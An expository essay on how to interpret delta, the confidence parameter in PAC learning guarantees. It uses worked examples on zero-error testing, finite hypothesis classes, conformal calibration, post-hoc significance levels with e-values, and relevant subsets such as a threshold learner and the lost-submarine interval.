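# Interpreting delta, the confidence parameter in PAC guarantees

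## What a PAC guarantee says

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for studying how much data an algorithm needs to learn a rule from examples. Its guarantees use two small numbers, epsilon and delta. Epsilon is the upper limit on the learned rule's error, and delta is the upper limit on the probability that the procedure produces a rule whose error exceeds epsilon. When both equal 0.01, people often shorten the guarantee to "99% confident that the error is below 1%". This is easy to misread because the 99% describes the procedure before anyone has seen data, and a listener may well apply it to the particular rule that was learned.

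The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the framework in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). He called a class of programs learnable if some algorithm can, in a feasible number of steps and with high probability, find a program that is nearly right. Earlier formal models of learning included E. Mark Gold's model of inductive inference, which rests on computability theory, and Vladimir Vapnik's statistical model, both mentioned in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025). Servedio writes that Valiant's work was new in insisting that computing time and amount of data both matter and can both be measured precisely.

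Valiant's definition does not use the name "probably approximately correct", which came later, according to the Royal Society's page about him. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) wrote of "probably approximately correct identification", shortened it to "pac-identification", and credited the criterion to Valiant. This is one of the earliest uses of the name in print, though perhaps not the first.

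### The definition and the order of its parts

Write D for the data distribution, a probability distribution over inputs together with their correct answers. The person running the procedure does not need to know D. The sample S consists of m independent draws from D. A learner is an algorithm that takes S and returns a model, written h_S because a different sample may lead to a different model. The true error of a model h, written L(h), is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a new input from D. A PAC guarantee then has this form:

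For every D in the stated family, P over S of (L(h_S) ≤ epsilon) ≥ 1 − delta.

The user first picks epsilon and delta, and the theorem gives a sample size m that depends on them but not on the distribution D. D can then be any distribution in the family, including the worst case for the learner. The sample is drawn after D is fixed. Delta is an upper bound on the probability, under D, of drawing a sample on which the learner returns a model with true error above epsilon.

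The guarantee holds for each D separately. It does not assign probabilities to the possible choices of D or average over them.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the sample, because the same D generates the examples and defines the error. Servedio illustrates this restriction with an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Moving "for every D" inside the probability would give a stronger claim: with probability at least 1 − delta over samples, the model has true error at most epsilon under every D. That claim is false for almost any learner, because if a model gets any input wrong, its true error is 100% under a distribution that puts all its weight on that input.

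The words "in the stated family" refer to the theorem's assumptions. In the standard definition that Servedio gives, the inputs may follow any distribution, but the correct answers must follow some rule from a class that the learner knows in advance. A reader has to check that condition before applying a guarantee, because delta bounds the probability of failure only within the family.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

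Writing out the definition of true error shows one probability sitting inside another:

P over S of ( P over x of (h_S errs on x) ≤ epsilon ) ≥ 1 − delta.

The inner probability is over new inputs x, with the model fixed, and epsilon is the limit set on it. The outer probability is over training samples, and delta bounds the chance that a sample produces a model whose error exceeds epsilon. Suppose 1,000 teams each draw their own sample from the same D and run the same learner, with epsilon and delta both at 0.01. On average, at most 10 teams end up with a model whose true error exceeds 1%. The other teams' models may still get up to 1% of new inputs wrong, but epsilon allows for those errors, so they don't violate the guarantee.

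Servedio explains why a theory of learning from random examples needs both epsilon and delta. A learner is unlikely to be exactly right, because some inputs are so rare that it would have to see practically everything to rule them out. It also can't be certain of being even approximately right, because its sample may happen to be very unrepresentative. More data reduces both risks but doesn't eliminate them.

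Valiant deliberately blurred the distinction a little in his own paper by using a single parameter h, with 1/h as the upper bound on both probabilities. This made his results simpler to state, though he noted that two independent parameters would be more precise. His example is an urn with a very large number of marbles of k different types. Someone wants to draw enough marbles that, with probability greater than 99%, the types in the sample account for all but 1% of the urn. Epsilon corresponds to the 1% of marbles whose types never turned up, and delta corresponds to the 1% chance that the sample misses more than that. The two figures are equal only because he used one parameter for both. By his formula, 2,921 draws are enough when there are ten types.

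Angluin and Laird illustrate epsilon and delta with a customs official who searches every traveller for a while and then forms a rule for spotting smugglers by sight. They set epsilon at 0.2 and delta at 0.02, so that the officials can be "98% sure that a single training period will result in an adequate rule". This wording correctly applies delta to a training period that has not yet happened. Their description of epsilon is less precise. They describe 0.2 as identifying smugglers at least 80% of the time, but by their own definition epsilon limits the rule's error rate over all travellers. If one traveller in a hundred is a smuggler, a rule that never stops anybody has a true error of only 1%, well within the 20% tolerance, even though it catches no smugglers.

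### A model fixed before testing

The simplest guarantee of this kind involves no learning. A developer has a finished model and wants to certify that its true error is at most 1%. She draws 459 fresh inputs from D, none of which were used to build or choose the model, and checks the model's answer on each. If the model makes no errors, she issues a certificate, which is the claim "this model's true error is at most 0.01". Otherwise, she issues nothing. We call this procedure the zero-error test.

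A model whose true error is above 1% answers any single test input correctly with probability below 0.99. The inputs are independent, so it answers all 459 correctly with probability below 0.99^459, which is about 0.00992. With 458 inputs this bound would be about 0.01002, so 459 is the smallest number that brings it under 1%. A model whose true error is 1% or less cannot produce a false certificate, because the certificate's claim is true of it.

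Call it a violation when the developer issues a certificate and the model's true error exceeds epsilon. Then for every D, and for every model that she could have brought to the test,

P over S of (violation) ≤ delta, with epsilon = delta = 0.01 and m = 459.

Here the sample determines only whether a certificate is issued. Unlike in learning, it has no effect on the model.

Delta is an upper limit on the chance that a bad model passes the test, and for most bad models the chance is far lower. A model with a true error of 2% passes about once in 10,600 tests, and one with a true error of 5% passes about six times in a hundred billion. Only models with a true error just above the allowed limit pass nearly 1% of the time. The test does not limit how often good models fail. A model with a true error of 0.1%, a tenth of what the certificate allows, still fails 37% of the time, because one wrong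 answer in 459 is enough to fail.

### Choosing from a finite class

The calculation above assumes that the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, but a learner picks a model that fits the sample after seeing it. Suppose the class H contains 2^20 (1,048,576) models, one of which is perfect while all the others have true errors just above 1%. Each bad model has a probability of about 0.0099 of making no mistakes on 459 examples, so on average about 10,400 bad models will make none. If the bad models err on unrelated inputs, a learner that picks at random among the models with no mistakes on the sample will almost certainly return a bad one.

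The remedy is a larger sample. Angluin and Laird give a one-paragraph argument for this. It assumes that the class of models is finite and contains a perfect model, and that the learner returns any model with no errors on the sample. Such a model always exists, because the perfect model makes no errors.

1. Fix a bad model, one with true error above epsilon. It agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − epsilon, and with all m examples with probability below (1 − epsilon)^m.
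2. This quantity is at most e^(−epsilon·m).
3. The probability that at least one bad model survives is no greater than the sum of their separate survival probabilities. (This step is the union bound.) The class contains fewer than |H| bad models, so the sum is below |H|·e^(−epsilon·m).
4. If no bad model survives, every survivor has true error at most epsilon, and it makes no difference which of them the learner returns.

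It remains to choose m so that |H|·e^(−epsilon·m) is at most delta. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/delta)) / epsilon.

For |H| = 2^20 and epsilon = delta = 0.01, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/delta) is 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.01 is 1,846.8, so the learner needs 1,847 examples. About 1,386 of these are due to the size of the class, and the remaining 461 are due to delta. The zero-error test gave 459 instead of 461 because it did not use the approximation in step 2.

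Under the formula, a much smaller delta requires only moderately more examples. Lowering delta from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the requirement from 1,847 to 2,768 examples, while halving epsilon at the original delta doubles it to 3,694. Zhang (2019) points out in *The PAC learning model*, a set of lecture notes, that delta can shrink as fast as m^(−5) without making the error bound much worse. A very small delta is therefore weak evidence of a large sample.

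The size of the class also enters the formula through a logarithm, which makes the result useful. UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of course slides, applies the formula to conjunctions of yes-or-no features, which are rules where each feature must be present, must be absent, or does not matter. Ten features allow 3^10 such rules, and the formula requires 312 examples when epsilon is 0.05 and delta is 0.01. With a hundred features, there are 3^100 rules, but the requirement rises only to 2,290 examples.

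Adding the survival probabilities in step 3 can greatly overestimate the chance that a bad model survives, because a sample on which two bad models survive is counted twice. If all the bad models err on exactly the same inputs, they survive or are eliminated together, so the chance that any of them survives is the same as for a single model. The actual violation probability may then be far below delta. Establishing this requires knowing more about D and the class than the theorem assumes, so delta has to be stated as an upper bound.

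One can also solve the inequality for the error bound at a given sample size, as Zhang does. With the same class and the same delta, 5,000 examples reduce the upper bound on the true error to about 0.37%.

Without the assumption of a perfect model, the learner needs many more examples. It can only aim to come close to the best model in the class, so epsilon bounds the gap between the learned model's true error and the best model's, rather than the learned model's true error itself. For this case, Zhang proves a bound of (2/epsilon²)(ln|H| + ln(2/delta)), which gives 383,226 examples for the numbers used above. Delta is still an upper bound on the probability, over samples, that the claim is false.

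### Confidence intervals, priors and posteriors

The confidence interval, which Jerzy Neyman developed in the 1930s, is an older statistical tool with the same structure as a PAC guarantee. It is a range that a fixed rule computes from the sample and that is meant to contain some unknown quantity. The rule's confidence level is the probability, over samples, that the range contains the true value, whatever that value is. In a footnote, Zhang equates delta with alpha, the statistician's symbol for the failure probability of an interval with confidence level 1 − alpha. Neyman refused to apply the confidence level to a single interval already computed from a sample.

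A PAC guarantee is closely related to a confidence interval. If a model makes no errors on the 459 test inputs, the standard one-sided 99% confidence interval for its true error runs from 0 to 0.998%, just within the 1% on the certificate. The main difference is that the developer chooses epsilon before the test, whereas the interval's upper end depends on the data.

Bayesian statistics instead starts with a prior, the probability that someone assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule uses the data to update the prior to a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (Shashua, 2008) uses the example of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. If someone assigns a prior of 0.75 to the coin being fair and then sees one head, the posterior is 0.714.

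The derivations above use no prior. A Bayesian would weight the possible distributions, or the possible true errors of the model, by how plausible they were beforehand. The PAC argument bounds the probability of a violation under each one separately, so it can give a delta of 0.01 without any assumption about how common bad models are.

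## What delta is a probability of

Delta is a probability over whatever is treated as random. In the definition of a PAC guarantee this is the sample, but people also attach deltas to tests of finished models, randomised training and computer simulations, where other things vary. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, make the general point that the meaning of a validity statement depends on what one treats as random, which may be the training data, the model's parameters or future observations. To interpret a quoted delta, it helps to ask what one would have to repeat, and what one would keep fixed, to see the failures whose probability it bounds.

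### Drawing the sample again

In PAC learning, a repetition means drawing m new examples from D and running the learner on them, which usually produces a different model. The claim "this model's true error is at most 1%" can therefore be true in one repetition and false in another. A repetition of the zero-error test keeps the same model and draws 459 new inputs. The claim is then either true in every repetition or false in every repetition, and only the developer's decision to issue it varies.

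A delta from a test doesn't describe the training process. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) analyzes a model that is trained once and calibrated once, so the randomness comes from the calibration data and future inputs, not from retraining. If a company retrains its model without repeating the test, the old delta does not apply to the new model.

### The learner's own random choices

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Haußmann and colleagues list random initialisation and the order of the mini-batches (the small groups of examples a neural network trains on in turn) among the causes, and they distinguish this "training variability" from variability due to the data. If the developer fixes the random seed in advance, the learner is deterministic and delta is again a probability over the sample alone. Otherwise, anyone stating the guarantee has to specify how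 it treats the seed.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) contrast two ways of doing this. Both apply to a learner that turns the sample into a probability distribution over models and then draws one model h from it:

P over S of (average true error of the possible h ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − delta

P over S and h of (true error of the drawn h ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − delta

With a bound of 1%, the averaged guarantee allows one drawn model in ten to have a true error of 10%, provided the others have none. The joint guarantee covers the single model that the learner draws, and repeating the procedure requires both a new sample and a new draw.

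A joint delta of 0.01 allows different patterns of failure. For example, every draw might be bad on 1% of samples, or 1% of draws might be bad on every sample. The guarantee also covers only one draw. If a developer trains ten times on the same sample and keeps the model she likes best, the union bound allows up to a 10% probability that it exceeds the PAC bound.

### Noise in a simulated certificate

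Randomized smoothing certifies that small changes to an input, such as an image, cannot change a classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that label has probability p above one half, no change smaller than sigma·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where sigma is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

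Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It picks a candidate label from a small batch of noisy copies, then runs the classifier on a fresh batch and computes a lower confidence bound for p. If all 1,000 copies in the fresh batch get the candidate label and the failure level is 0.001, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993. With sigma at 0.25, this bound gives a certified radius of about 0.62.

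Here the model and the input both stay fixed, and each repetition draws new noise around the same input. The data distribution D plays no part. The failure level applies to each certified input separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 images at 0.001 should expect up to 10 false certificates. By the union bound, a level of one in a million per image keeps the chance of even one false certificate to at most 1%. Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021) divide their delta the same way in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*. They learn a simplified model of a physical system from separate samples for each pair of state and control input, and allow each pair a failure probability of delta divided by the number of pairs.

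Simulation noise is also the easiest of these kinds of randomness to reduce, because generating more noisy copies takes only computing time, while more training or test data has to be collected from the real world.

### The distribution over calibration samples

Most PAC results give only a bound on one tail of the distribution over samples. For split conformal prediction, we can write down the whole distribution. This method turns a trained classifier into one that returns a set of labels, and it uses held-out calibration data to decide how large the sets must be. The following example uses 1,000 calibration points and a target miss rate of 10%.

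1. Give each calibration point a score for how badly the model did on its correct label, for instance one minus the probability that the model assigned to that label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 901st smallest as the threshold (901 is 0.9 × 1,001, rounded up).
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

The coverage of the resulting system is the probability that its set contains the correct label for a new input from D. Coverage depends on the threshold, which depends on the 1,000 points drawn. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that running the method twice with fresh calibration data gives two different coverages, even when each is measured on unlimited validation data.

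To find how they differ, we can replace each score with its percentile, the share of all possible scores that lie below it. If the calibration points are independent and scores never tie, the percentiles are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and the coverage equals the 901st smallest of them. The coverage therefore follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, with a mean of 901/1,001, or about 0.900, and a standard deviation of about 0.0095. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the formula for any calibration size. The derivation doesn't depend on D or the quality of the classifier, so a poor classifier has the same distribution of coverage as a good one, but it returns larger sets.

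Suppose that 1,000 teams each calibrate the same classifier on their own 1,000 points. On average, their true coverages fall as follows:

| True coverage | Teams out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| below 88% | 21 |
| 88% to 89% | 123 |
| 89% to 90% | 340 |
| 90% to 91% | 368 |
| 91% to 92% | 134 |
| above 92% | 14 |

If every team claims at least 88% coverage, 21 of them are wrong, so the claim's delta is 0.021. Delta is the area under the Beta curve to the left of the claimed coverage. With only 100 calibration points, the curve is about three times as wide, and the same claim has a delta of about 0.23.

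The advertised 90% is the mean of the curve. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard conformal guarantee controls only the mean, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavourable calibration sample occurs. Nearly half of the teams (484) have coverage below 90%, but the standard guarantee still holds because its probability averages over both calibration samples and new inputs.

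A user who wants at least 90% coverage with a delta of 0.01 has to move the whole curve to the right. Setting the threshold at the 922nd smallest score does this, but it raises the average coverage to 92.1% and makes the sets larger. Zwart's method automates this step by finding the least conservative threshold that satisfies the user's requested miss rate and delta. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same Beta curve to calculate how many calibration points to collect.

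A deployed system is one point on this curve. Its coverage might be 0.893 or 0.911, and the operator doesn't know which. Zwart calls such rates "fixed but unknown constants". The operator can estimate the coverage from labelled data that wasn't used to choose the threshold, since the number of misses in that data follows a binomial distribution. The resulting confidence interval has its own delta, which is a probability over repeated draws of the new data with the threshold held fixed.

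### A ceiling that the user chooses

When scores cannot tie, the conformal tail area, which comes from a Beta distribution, is the exact failure rate under every D. When ties are possible, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that this area is an upper bound on the chance that coverage falls below any given level. Delta is usually an upper bound in PAC learning too, because both must hold for the least favourable distribution in the family.

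The actual violation rate can be far below delta. For the class of 2^20 models from the finite-class calculation, with 1,847 examples and epsilon and delta both at 0.01, the rate depends on D. If every bad model errs just over 1% of the time, and they err on unrelated inputs, the rate can come close to 1%. If every bad model errs 5% of the time, the same union bound puts the rate below 10^−35. If no model in the class is bad under D, the rate is zero. The theorem gives a delta of 0.01 in all three cases, so a delta of 0.01 doesn't mean that one run in a hundred will fail.

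The user also picks delta, so it is hard to treat as a measurement of anything. Suppose two developers test the same model at epsilon = 0.01. One sets delta at 0.05 and needs 299 error-free answers, the other sets it at 0.01 and needs 459, and the model passes both tests. One developer then reports 95% confidence and the other 99%, although the model's true error is the same, because the figures describe how strict the tests were.

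### Why delta comes before the data

Suppose a developer runs 600 tests and the model makes no errors. She computes 0.99^600, which is about 0.0024, and might want to announce 99.76% confidence that the true error is at most 1%. The 0.0024 is a p-value, the upper limit on the probability that a model with a true error above 1% would do this well. Whether it is also a delta depends on what she would have announced after other results.

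If she had committed herself to running 600 tests and issuing a certificate only if there were no errors, 0.0024 would be a legitimate delta, because this is the zero-error test with a larger sample. But suppose she would have computed a p-value whatever the result, and after one error would have issued a certificate with the p-value of 0.017 instead. A model with a true error just above 1% makes no errors 0.24% of the time and exactly one error 1.46% of the time. She would therefore issue a false certificate in 1.70% of repetitions, which is about seven times the failure rate stated on the certificate marked 0.0024.

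*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a common form of this habit, in which analysts report whichever of the conventional levels 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 their result beats. The usual guarantee for p-values holds only for levels the analyst fixed before seeing the data.

The difference is whether "for all delta" is outside or inside the probability statement. A standard guarantee puts it outside and has the form "for each delta, with probability at least 1 − delta over samples, the claim made at level delta is true". Viallard and colleagues state their theorems this way. The classical bound they start from has "for all Q" inside the probability statement, where Q is the learner's distribution over models. A user may therefore choose Q after seeing the data, but not delta.

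The claims at all levels of delta are not guaranteed to be true at once with probability at least 1 − delta, as the zero-error test shows. After 459 clean answers, the upper confidence limit on the true error is about 1% at a delta of 0.01, 0.15% at a delta of 0.5 and 0.023% at a delta of 0.9. A model with a true error of 0.1% gives 459 clean answers 63% of the time, and each time the claim at a delta of 0.9 is false. So the probability that all the claims are true for this model is at most 37%, and choosing a smaller delta for the joint statement does not change that.

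### Levels chosen from the data

Statisticians have recently worked out a weaker condition under which an analyst may choose the level afterwards. Write delta-hat for a delta that depends on the sample, and 1(violation) for a quantity that equals 1 if a violation occurs and 0 if not. The condition is that for every D in the family,

E[1(violation) / delta-hat] ≤ 1,

where E is the average over samples. If delta-hat is a constant, this reduces to the familiar requirement that the violation probability is at most delta. If it varies, a false certificate counts for more the smaller the delta-hat printed on it: one marked 0.001 counts ten times as much as one marked 0.01.

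The developer with 600 tests fails this condition. For a model just above the 1% limit, her clean runs contribute 0.0024/0.0024 = 1 to the average, and her runs with one error contribute 0.0146/0.0170 = 0.86, for a total of 1.86. *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2023) gives a similar example, in which an analyst claims significance at the 1% level if the p-value allows it and otherwise tests at 5%. The average is then 1.8. If the analyst instead reports the p-value itself as the level, and the p-value can take any value between 0 and 1, the average is infinite.

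Koning's derivation also gives a precise form to the contrast between each delta and all delta at once. With V(delta) for the event that the claim at level delta is a violation, the ordinary guarantee and the post-hoc guarantee are

sup over delta of E[1(V(delta)) / delta] ≤ 1

E[sup over delta of 1(V(delta)) / delta] ≤ 1,

where "sup" picks out the worst level. In the ordinary guarantee the worst level is the same for every sample. In the post-hoc guarantee it may change with the sample, as it would for an analyst who looks first.

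An analyst can satisfy the post-hoc condition with an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. The analyst issues a certificate at level delta-hat only if the e-value is at least 1/delta-hat. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) credits Peter Grünwald with the result that this rule satisfies the condition. The quantity averaged in the condition is 1/delta-hat when the analyst issues a certificate and zero otherwise, so it never exceeds the e-value. Its average is therefore at most the average e-value, which is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

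For the 600 tests, the hypothesis is that the model's true error is above 1%. The developer starts a running score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 for each correct answer and by 0.1 for each wrong one. Each factor is the probability of that result for a model that errs 0.1% of the time, divided by its probability for a model that errs 1% of the time. At a true error of exactly 1% the average factor is 0.999 + 0.001 = 1, and at any higher error it is lower, so the final score is an e-value. After 600 correct answers the score is 228, which allows a delta-hat of 0.0044. With one error it is 22.6, which allows 0.044. The developer may report whichever delta-hat applies, though both are weaker than the corresponding p-values of 0.0024 and 0.017.

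She could also choose harsher factors, multiplying the score by 1/0.99 for a correct answer and by zero for a wrong one. After 600 correct answers, the score is then 416 and delta-hat is 0.0024, the number she first wanted. But a single error rules out any certificate. An ordinary test requires the same commitment for 0.0024 to be legitimate.

Choosing the level after seeing the data can require much stronger evidence, depending on the problem. Koning gives the example of testing whether a normal distribution has mean 0 or mean 1 from one observation. A test with its level fixed in advance at 5% rejects mean 0 once the observation is about 3.14 times as probable under mean 1 as under mean 0. The post-hoc test Koning compares it with requires a ratio of 20.

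Koning first presented the average of this ratio as a choice, noting that one could measure the distortion by a difference instead. In *Axioms for validity* (2026), he derives it from three requirements: validity depends only on how often each decision is reported, it agrees with the classical definition when the level is constant, and choosing the level without looking at the data cannot make valid tests invalid or invalid tests valid. Only the average ratio meets all three. Some work on conformal prediction uses a different condition, that the violation probability is at most the average of delta-hat. That average includes samples on which the analyst certifies nothing, so large values there can offset very small ones reported on false certificates.

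Most readers would want a stronger condition than any of these, namely that the violation rate is at most 0.0024 among the samples on which the developer announces 0.0024. Koning shows that no useful test can meet this condition for every data-dependent choice of level, because the only tests that do never reject. In the developer's case, if her model's true error is just above 1%, every certificate she marks 0.0024 is false.

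## What follows once the sample is fixed

People usually think about delta after training, when the sample is already fixed. If the learner is deterministic and D is fixed, the sample determines the model h_S and its true error L(h_S), which might be 0.4% or 1.3%. The developer doesn't know this number, but her certificate "true error at most 1%" is already either true or false. Rerunning the learner on the same sample would produce the same model, so it wouldn't change whether the certificate is true.

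In symbols, P(violation | S = s) is 0 or 1 for every sample s. The average of these values over samples drawn from D is the overall violation rate, which is at most delta. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, derives the same relation for confidence intervals and describes the two probabilities as one model viewed at a coarser and a finer level of information. The finer level is of little practical use because, as Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021) point out in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, conditioning on the full data gives one or zero depending on the truth, which the analyst doesn't know.

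Delta bounds a pre-data probability, which is computed over all the samples that could be drawn. A post-data probability is conditional on the drawn sample or on some feature of it. Conditioning on a feature is often more informative than conditioning on the whole sample, and it can give a violation rate far from delta.

### Learning a threshold

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. Inputs below an unknown threshold t are negative and inputs above it are positive, and t lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The learner receives 459 labelled examples and places its own threshold at the largest negative example.

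The learner's threshold is never above t, so the model errs only on inputs between that threshold and t. Because inputs are uniform, the model's true error equals the distance between these two points. This distance exceeds 0.01 only if none of the 459 examples lands in the last 0.01 before t, which happens with probability 0.99^459, or about 0.99%. The learner therefore has a PAC guarantee with epsilon and delta both at 0.01, and its violation rate is almost equal to delta.

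After training, the developer can measure the gap between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. The true threshold lies somewhere in this gap, and the learner's threshold is at the gap's lower end. If the gap is 0.01 or less, the true error can't exceed 0.01 and a violation is impossible. For a wider gap, the violation rate depends on where t falls within it:

1. Take any two short lengths u and v. The probability that no example lands within u below t or within v above t is (1 − u − v)^459.
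2. This depends only on the sum u + v. Among samples with a given gap g, every way of dividing the gap between the two sides of t is therefore equally likely, and the distance from the learner's threshold to t is uniform between 0 and g.
3. A violation occurs if this distance exceeds 0.01, which has probability 1 − 0.01/g when g is above 0.01. At a gap of 0.02 the violation rate is 50%, and at a gap of 0.05 it is 80%.

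To find how often the gap exceeds 0.01, join the ends of the interval to form a circle and treat t as one more point on it. The 460 distances between neighbouring points are interchangeable, so the two distances on either side of t have the same joint distribution as the first two distances clockwise from t. The gap is therefore distributed like the distance from t to the second example clockwise. That distance exceeds 0.01 if at most one of the 459 examples lands in the first 0.01, so the probability is

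0.99^459 + 459 × 0.01 × 0.99^458 = 0.0099 + 0.0460 = 0.0559.

About 5.6% of samples have a gap above 0.01, and all the violations occur among them. Their violation rate is 0.0099/0.0559, or about 18%. A finer division of the samples gives:

| Gap | Share of samples | Violation rate within the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0.01 | 94.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 to 0.015 | 4.8% | 14% | 0.67% |
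| 0.015 to 0.02 | 0.7% | 40% | 0.27% |
| above 0.02 | 0.1% | 55% | 0.05% |

The contributions add up to the original 0.99%. Gaps of 0.05 or more occur in only about 1.5 samples per billion.

None of this uses a prior. The true threshold t stays fixed throughout, and the rates are the same whether it is 0.3 or 0.7. The word "uniform" in step 2 describes how samples fall around a fixed t, which requires no assumption about how plausible different values of t are. Restricting t to between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps the chance that a sample is missing one of the two labels to at most about two in 10^21.

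The developer can make a better claim by certifying that the true error is at most 0.99 times the gap. Among samples with any given gap width, this claim is false 1% of the time. The average gap is about 0.0043, so this limit on the error is usually well below 1%. After an unlucky sample with a gap of 0.03, it rises to 2.97%.

### Why the uniform distribution matters

The overall violation rate of 0.99% doesn't depend on the inputs being uniform. Under any continuous distribution with more than 1% of inputs below t, a violation requires all 459 examples to miss the 1% of inputs just below t, and the probability of that is still 0.99%.

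The violation rates for particular gaps do depend on D, because the developer measures the gap as a length, while the true error is a share of inputs. Suppose D produces no inputs within 0.1 of t. The gap then exceeds 0.2 in every sample, so the violation rate among samples with gaps above 0.01 is the overall rate of 0.99%. If D instead concentrates half of its inputs in a tiny region just below t, the true error could be large even when the gap is very short.

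A developer who knows D can calculate the share of inputs that fall in the gap, and the figures above then apply to that share. If she doesn't know D, she can estimate the share by counting how many fresh inputs land in the gap, which may be cheap because those inputs don't need labels.

### Relevant subsets

The samples with gaps above 0.01 form a relevant subset. A relevant subset is a set of samples that the analyst can recognise from the data alone, and on which the violation rate differs from the overall rate whatever the unknown truth is (t in the example).

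*Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with coining the phrase "recognizable subset" in 1956. The phrase refers to cases that an observer can identify as having a different probability from the larger set they belong to. Fisher thought that a probability statement should apply only where no such subset exists. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* describes how Fisher used this idea to criticize B. L. Welch's test for comparing the means of two normal populations. When the two sample variances are equal, Welch's test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated level allows.

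Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, turned the idea into a betting game. In Cousins's version, Peter announces confidence limits at the 95% level and must accept bets against them at 19 to 1. Paula sees only the data Peter sees, but she can choose when to bet.

For the threshold learner, 99% confidence corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. If Paula stakes $1 on every sample, she loses an average of about 80 cents per hundred bets. If she bets only when the gap exceeds 0.01, she wins about 18 of every hundred bets, for an average profit of about $1,670, whatever the value of t.

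Buehler defines two strengths of this effect. Let gamma be the stated confidence level, C a set of samples, and A the analyst's claim. C is semi-relevant if P(A | C) is below gamma for every value of the unknown quantity, or above gamma for every value. It is relevant if the difference is also at least some fixed amount c > 0 for every value. In the threshold example, the claim is true in about 82% of wide-gap samples instead of 99%, so the set of wide-gap samples is relevant with c = 0.16.

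Robinson's *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979) gave a systematic set of definitions and began to work out their consequences. As Casella describes Robinson's framework, Paula can choose how much to bet based on the data, not just whether to bet. Robinson also helped settle how much to demand of a procedure. He concluded that ruling out all semi-relevant subsets was too strict, because even respectable methods often have them. He thought it was about right to rule out relevant subsets on which a claim is true less often than stated.

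### The lost submarine

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from estimation that works in much the same way. A 10-metre submarine is lost, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along its length. Two bubbles rise from independent, uniformly random points along the submarine. Rescuers want to locate the hatch from where the bubbles surface.

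One procedure is to report the interval between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so half of the time they come from opposite sides and the interval contains the hatch. It is therefore a 50% confidence interval.

If the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, they can't have come from the same half of the submarine, so the interval certainly contains the hatch. If they are half a metre apart, their midpoint is uniformly distributed over a 9.5-metre stretch centred on the hatch. The interval then contains the hatch only if the midpoint is within 0.25 metres of it, which has probability 0.5/9.5, or about 5%. The bubbles are more than 5 metres apart a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, the interval contains the hatch a third of the time on average, so the overall probability that it contains the hatch is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

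The distance between the bubbles corresponds to the gap in the threshold example. This distance has the same distribution wherever the submarine is, so it doesn't directly help locate the hatch, but it affects how far to trust the interval. Statisticians call such a feature an ancillary statistic. The gap is also one, apart from negligible effects at the ends of the interval.

Morey and colleagues compare several 50% procedures for the same problem. One gives an interval that extends 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint between the bubbles. When the bubbles are half a metre apart, this interval contains the hatch about 31% of the time. Another procedure gives the middle half of the locations that the bubbles leave possible, and this interval contains the hatch 50% of the time however far apart the bubbles are. Morey and colleagues derive it from a prior that treats all locations as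 equally plausible, but its 50% rate holds for every fixed location of the hatch, just as the 1% rate holds for the claim based on 0.99 times the gap.

The procedure that classical theory ranks highest excludes wrong locations more often on average than any of the others. But when the bubbles are half a metre apart, it reports the interval between them, which contains the hatch only 5% of the time. A procedure can therefore perform well on average and still have relevant subsets.

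### A learner with recognisable failures

The threshold learner's failures are concentrated in wide-gap samples, but even on those, most of its certificates are true. A learner can also satisfy a PAC guarantee and still fail almost every time on certain easily recognisable samples.

Suppose the threshold learner gets 688 examples, which lowers its violation rate at epsilon = 0.01 to just under 0.001. Suppose we also modify it to return its model with all answers reversed whenever the first input is the largest of the first 112. Under any continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/112, or about 0.0089. By the union bound, the modified learner's violation rate is below 0.01, so it has a valid PAC guarantee with epsilon and delta both at 0.01.

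When the rule applies, the returned model is almost certainly useless. If the original model had a true error of at most 1%, the reversed one has a true error of at least 99%. When the rule doesn't apply, the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. The developer can tell which case she is in from the order of 112 numbers, without knowing the input distribution.

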